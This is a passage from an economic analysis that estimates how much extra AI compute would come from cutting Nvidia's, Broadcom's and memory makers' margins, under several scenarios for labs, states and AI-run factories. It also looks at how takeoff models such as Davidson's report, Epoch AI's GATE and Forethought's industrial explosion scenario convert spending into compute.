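The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, removing Nvidia's whole margin would give a buyer as much extra compute as ten months of normal growth. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that faster rate, the same gain equals about eight months of growth.

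These figures apply the price cut to everything Nvidia sells, including processors and networking. Cutting only the price of GPUs would add much less compute. Nvidia's planned Ohio campus would have about 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $55,000 each, the GPUs would cost $19 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Nvidia's $40 billion. Selling only the GPUs at their manufacturing cost would raise compute by a factor of 1.4, equal to about four months of growth (own calculation, 2026 inputs).

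Reaching the upper bound also requires more buildings and power. Kress said the five largest cloud companies would invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If all of the $1.3 trillion were spent on Vera Rubin sites, it would pay for about 22 gigawatts. If Nvidia sold at manufacturing cost, it would pay for 43 gigawatts, so the extra chips would need another 21 gigawatts of electricity (own calculation, August 2026 inputs). Huang told analysts that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, and Rasgon describes utility-scale power as a key bottleneck.

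### A gain that happens once

Cutting margins to zero would raise compute per dollar only once. After that, it would stay at the higher level but grow no faster than before.

The gain also arrives gradually, because lower prices increase only new purchases. Suppose installed compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, no chips retire, and a price cut makes each year's purchases 2.2 times as large. There would be 1.7 times as much compute as without the cut after one year, and twice as much after two (own calculation).

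A continuing fall in cost brings a smaller gain at first but has no such ceiling. If engineers lowered the cost of compute so that a fixed budget bought 20% more each year, that budget would buy 2.2 times as much after a little over four years and about six times as much after ten.

The one-off gain would save even less time in a very fast takeoff. If compute were doubling every three months, a 2.2-fold gain would equal less than three and a half months of growth.

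A one-off gain in compute could still have lasting effects if AI was doing the research. Twice as much compute would let a lab run more experiments or more copies of an AI researcher, and any discoveries would remain after the gain had passed. How much that matters depends on whether compute or something else, such as good ideas or physical testing, limits the research.

### A lab that rents at market prices

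Some AI labs rent most of their compute, so the price they pay includes the cloud company's margin as well as Nvidia's. In an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the rent OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute at $10–13 billion per gigawatt a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning that compute at $8.5 billion, which would leave the cloud company with 15–35% of the rent (own calculation, 2025 and 2026 inputs).

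Nvidia's products account for about $6 billion of the yearly cost of a Blackwell gigawatt. If Nvidia sold them at a quarter of the price and the cloud company passed on the whole saving, the lab's yearly rent would fall by $4.5 billion, and the lab could afford 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute.

Neither company has to do so. A lab with a long contract keeps paying the agreed rent when hardware gets cheaper, and during a shortage the cloud company can easily find another customer. For a lab that rents, the most likely gain in the first year or two is therefore close to zero.

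The lab could still get more compute by outbidding others. Nvidia expects labs that rely on its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If a takeoff raised these labs' revenue enough to outbid every other customer, they would get about four times as many chips from the same factories, a bigger gain than if Nvidia sold at cost. Everyone else would get none, and the world's total would stay the same.

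### A lab with its own chips

Google already avoids some of the margin. Broadcom's estimated 60% margin on TPUs means Google pays 2.5 times the manufacturing cost, compared with about four times for a buyer of Nvidia systems. If those multiples applied to all the hardware that Nvidia would otherwise supply, Google's budget would already buy 1.4 times as much compute as it would at Nvidia's prices. Removing Broadcom's margin would increase that by another factor of 1.6 (own calculation, 2025 and 2026 inputs).

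Rasgon estimates a smaller gain from the first step, with the same capital buying nearly 19% more racks if they use custom chips sold at a margin of around 50% instead of Nvidia's GB200. In the formula, this gain implies that chips make up 27–32% of the capital cost, if Nvidia's margin on them is 75–80% (own calculation). The difference comes mostly from what counts as an accelerator. Rasgon seems to reprice only the chips, while the 1.4 comes from repricing Nvidia's whole bill.

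A company with its own chips can also ask its manufacturing partner for a lower fee, take over more of the design work, or use all of its chips itself instead of renting some out. Google's supply has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

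Margins probably explain little of that growth. Some of it came from shipping more powerful chips, and for the rest Google needed the same scarce supplies as Nvidia. In a takeoff too, avoiding Nvidia's price would not by itself increase chip production.

### A state that orders production at cost

A government could go further and order companies to supply accelerators at cost, as part of a national AI project. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, so it could in principle get the 2.2-fold gain from removing Nvidia's margin. The 2.8-fold gain would need the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix do most of their manufacturing.

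While factories are full, an order to sell at cost would only save the government money. The government could also leave prices alone and raise money by taxing the profits. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16–18% in fiscal 2027. At the October 2026 rate of profit, raising the tax rate to 50% would bring in roughly $26 billion a quarter, enough to buy about 0.4 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity at full price (own calculation).

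A government could also get more compute by having factories make accelerators instead of other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. Most of the rest went to chips for phones, computers and other products, so a government that accepted fewer of those could get plenty of wafers for processor dies. Advanced packaging has almost no other users, so a government could gain little by redirecting it.

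Memory is between the two. TrendForce expects HBM to use 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. Doubling that share would double the supply of HBM, but leave 28% fewer wafers for all other DRAM (own calculation). It would also require twice as much capacity for drilling, stacking and testing the dies, which takes years to build. Within months, a state could probably do no more than direct most of the accelerators already being made to one project. That might give the chosen lab several times more compute than lower margins could, but would leave less for every other user.

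### AI-run factories

The upper bound is most realistic if AI systems and robots can build and run factories. They would need to add capacity for every input, including chipmaking machines, wafers, memory, substrates, packaging and power equipment. If they doubled capacity for everything except lithography machines, lithography would still limit the supply of accelerators, and the makers of those machines could collect much of the profit that others had lost.

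If expansion succeeded everywhere, competition would push prices towards resource cost. A company that owned most of the factories could still charge outsiders more, but it would pay only the resource cost for the accelerators it used itself.

The cost of everything else would probably fall too. The formula then needs a second factor, H, for the fall in other costs:

compute gain = 1 / (s/F + (1 − s)/H)

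If hardware makes up 72% of compute spending and its price falls to a ninth, the same budget buys 2.8 times as much compute. If the price of everything else also halves, it buys 4.5 times as much (own calculation).

Growth in production would soon matter more than either figure. If factories doubled their output every year, they would make eight times as many accelerators after three years and 32 times as many after five. Lower margins would make accelerators cheaper for buyers in the first year, but would contribute little to the total increase in compute by the fifth.

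### A takeoff could widen margins first

All of these gains assume that prices fall. There is a strong case that a takeoff would raise prices, at least at first, because compute would become more valuable much faster than anyone could build factories.

The rise in memory makers' margins in 2026 is the best evidence. Kress called memory prices extreme and said they were heading higher, and she attributed the shortage to the same surge in demand that was driving Nvidia's growth. Higher memory prices squeezed Nvidia's margin without making accelerators cheaper.

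The formula also applies to price rises. If the price of all Nvidia's hardware doubled, F would be one half, and a fixed budget would buy 42% less compute (own calculation with a 72% share). A lab would need to spend 72% more to buy the same amount.

Rents suggest that some users would pay such prices. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack. A buyer sure of collecting $6.6 million a year for five years could pay about $26 million for a rack that sells for $3 million and still earn a normal return (own calculation, January 2026 inputs and Epoch AI's yearly factors).

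Few buyers could be sure of that. At 7,500 to 10,000 racks per gigawatt, the labs' rents of $10–13 billion come to only $1.0–1.7 million per rack (own calculation). Most capacity goes to large customers on long contracts, and if cloud companies tried to rent out all their racks at the quoted rates, those rates would fall. But the quoted rates show that Nvidia's price in early 2026 was far below what compute was worth to the users who valued it most. In a takeoff, many more users might value it that highly.

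The 60% rise in Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt from Blackwell to Vera Rubin is weaker evidence, because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment in each data centre and each gigawatt supports far more computation. Nvidia's margin fell slightly over the same period.

A takeoff could also weaken some sellers while strengthening others. Capable AI could rewrite software for a different accelerator in hours and help rivals design better chips, so customers would have less reason to stay with Nvidia. But this wouldn't help a chip designer that couldn't get memory. In that case, the profit would move from Nvidia to the memory makers, TSMC and the owners of power plants, and a buyer's total bill might not fall.

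The experience of 2026 is a better guide to a takeoff that starts with software than to one in which robots already build factories quickly, because software can improve in weeks while a chip plant takes years. Margins seem more likely to widen for the first year or two, and could fall once new capacity opens. If research moved fast enough, the most important developments might happen before the extra compute arrived.

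### How takeoff models turn money into compute

Most takeoff models convert spending into compute with a single number, the operations a dollar buys. Whether that number is based on the accelerators' sale price or their manufacturing cost affects the models in different ways.

Davidson's compute-centric report (2023) uses sale prices. It calculates the compute in a training run by multiplying the money spent by the operations per dollar, which rise over time with hardware research. This gives the right amount of compute as long as spending is also at market prices. For a lab that rents chips, switching only the operations per dollar to manufacturing cost would overstate the number of chips it could afford by a factor of about four.

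Manufacturing costs matter more for the model's assumption about the return to hardware research. Davidson needs to know how much each increase in research improves operations per dollar, but past prices reflect both that improvement and changes in markups. Suppose someone estimated the return from prices in 2023–2025, when performance per dollar of price grew by 49% a year. If performance per dollar of manufacturing cost grew by only 30% a year, the low end of the range estimated for that period, the true return was about a third lower, and hardware would improve more slowly in the takeoff than the model predicts.

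The error is smaller over a longer price record, and its direction may reverse. If Nvidia's markup doubled in the nine years to 2025, the true return was about 19% higher than the return estimated from prices (own calculation). Davidson's estimate uses many years of GPU prices, so this smaller error is more relevant to it.

In Davidson's central estimate, AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. If lower margins doubled the available compute during those years, the effect would be noticeable but much smaller than the gains from better software and higher spending in the model.

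Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also starts from a sale price, $40,000 for an H100. Using the H100's estimated manufacturing cost of $3,100 instead would raise the starting figure about 13-fold, to roughly 10¹⁹ operations per dollar. That would greatly exaggerate what the economy could build, because the figure covers only the chip and not the server, building and power it needs. For a whole Blackwell site, selling Nvidia's products at a quarter of their price raises compute only 1.9-fold (own calculation, 2022–2025 inputs).

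There is still a good argument for using resource cost in GATE, as long as it includes the rest of the data centre. GATE models a whole economy, which could in principle invest Nvidia's profit in more compute. It also includes adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive when it grows quickly. The $40,000 price already includes some scarcity rent because it comes from a shortage, so combining it with adjustment costs may count the cost of rapid growth twice.

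GATE limits hardware to 10²³ operations per dollar, about 100,000 times the starting point, or nearly 17 doublings. Physics may limit how many operations a chip can do with a given amount of energy or material, but the number per dollar also depends on the seller's markup. If the limit assumes that sellers still charge four times their cost, removing the markup would raise it by two doublings. If it assumes sales at cost, some of the 17 doublings come from falling margins rather than better technology.

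In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which AI first raises human workers' output by directing them, and then robot factories build more robot factories. Forethought argues that such factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. This replication time depends on machines, materials and energy, so it is much closer to a measure of resource cost than of sale price.

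A yearly doubling is slower than the nine-month doubling in AI computing capacity. But much of the recent growth in compute came from better chips and from companies spending a larger share of their money on AI, and neither can continue at this rate forever. Forethought's doubling, by contrast, would apply to the industrial base itself.

Using sale prices would change Forethought's result, because a markup would slow growth for as long as it lasted. The one-off formula leaves this out and only changes the level of output once. Suppose a chip plant takes $1 billion of resources to build and produces $1 billion of resources a year after running costs (invented figures). It can reproduce itself in one year. If the owner has to buy the machines for the next plant at four times their resource cost, it takes four years.

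Whether this slowdown happens depends on what the machine sellers do with their profits. If they spend the other $3 billion on building their own plants, the whole economy grows as fast as it would without the markup, and only the ownership of the new plants differs. If they pay it out and shareholders spend it on other things, growth is slower. Nvidia returned 60% of its free cash flow to shareholders in the first half of fiscal 2027. Some of those shareholders may have reinvested the money in AI, so the 60% is only a rough guide to how much left the industry.
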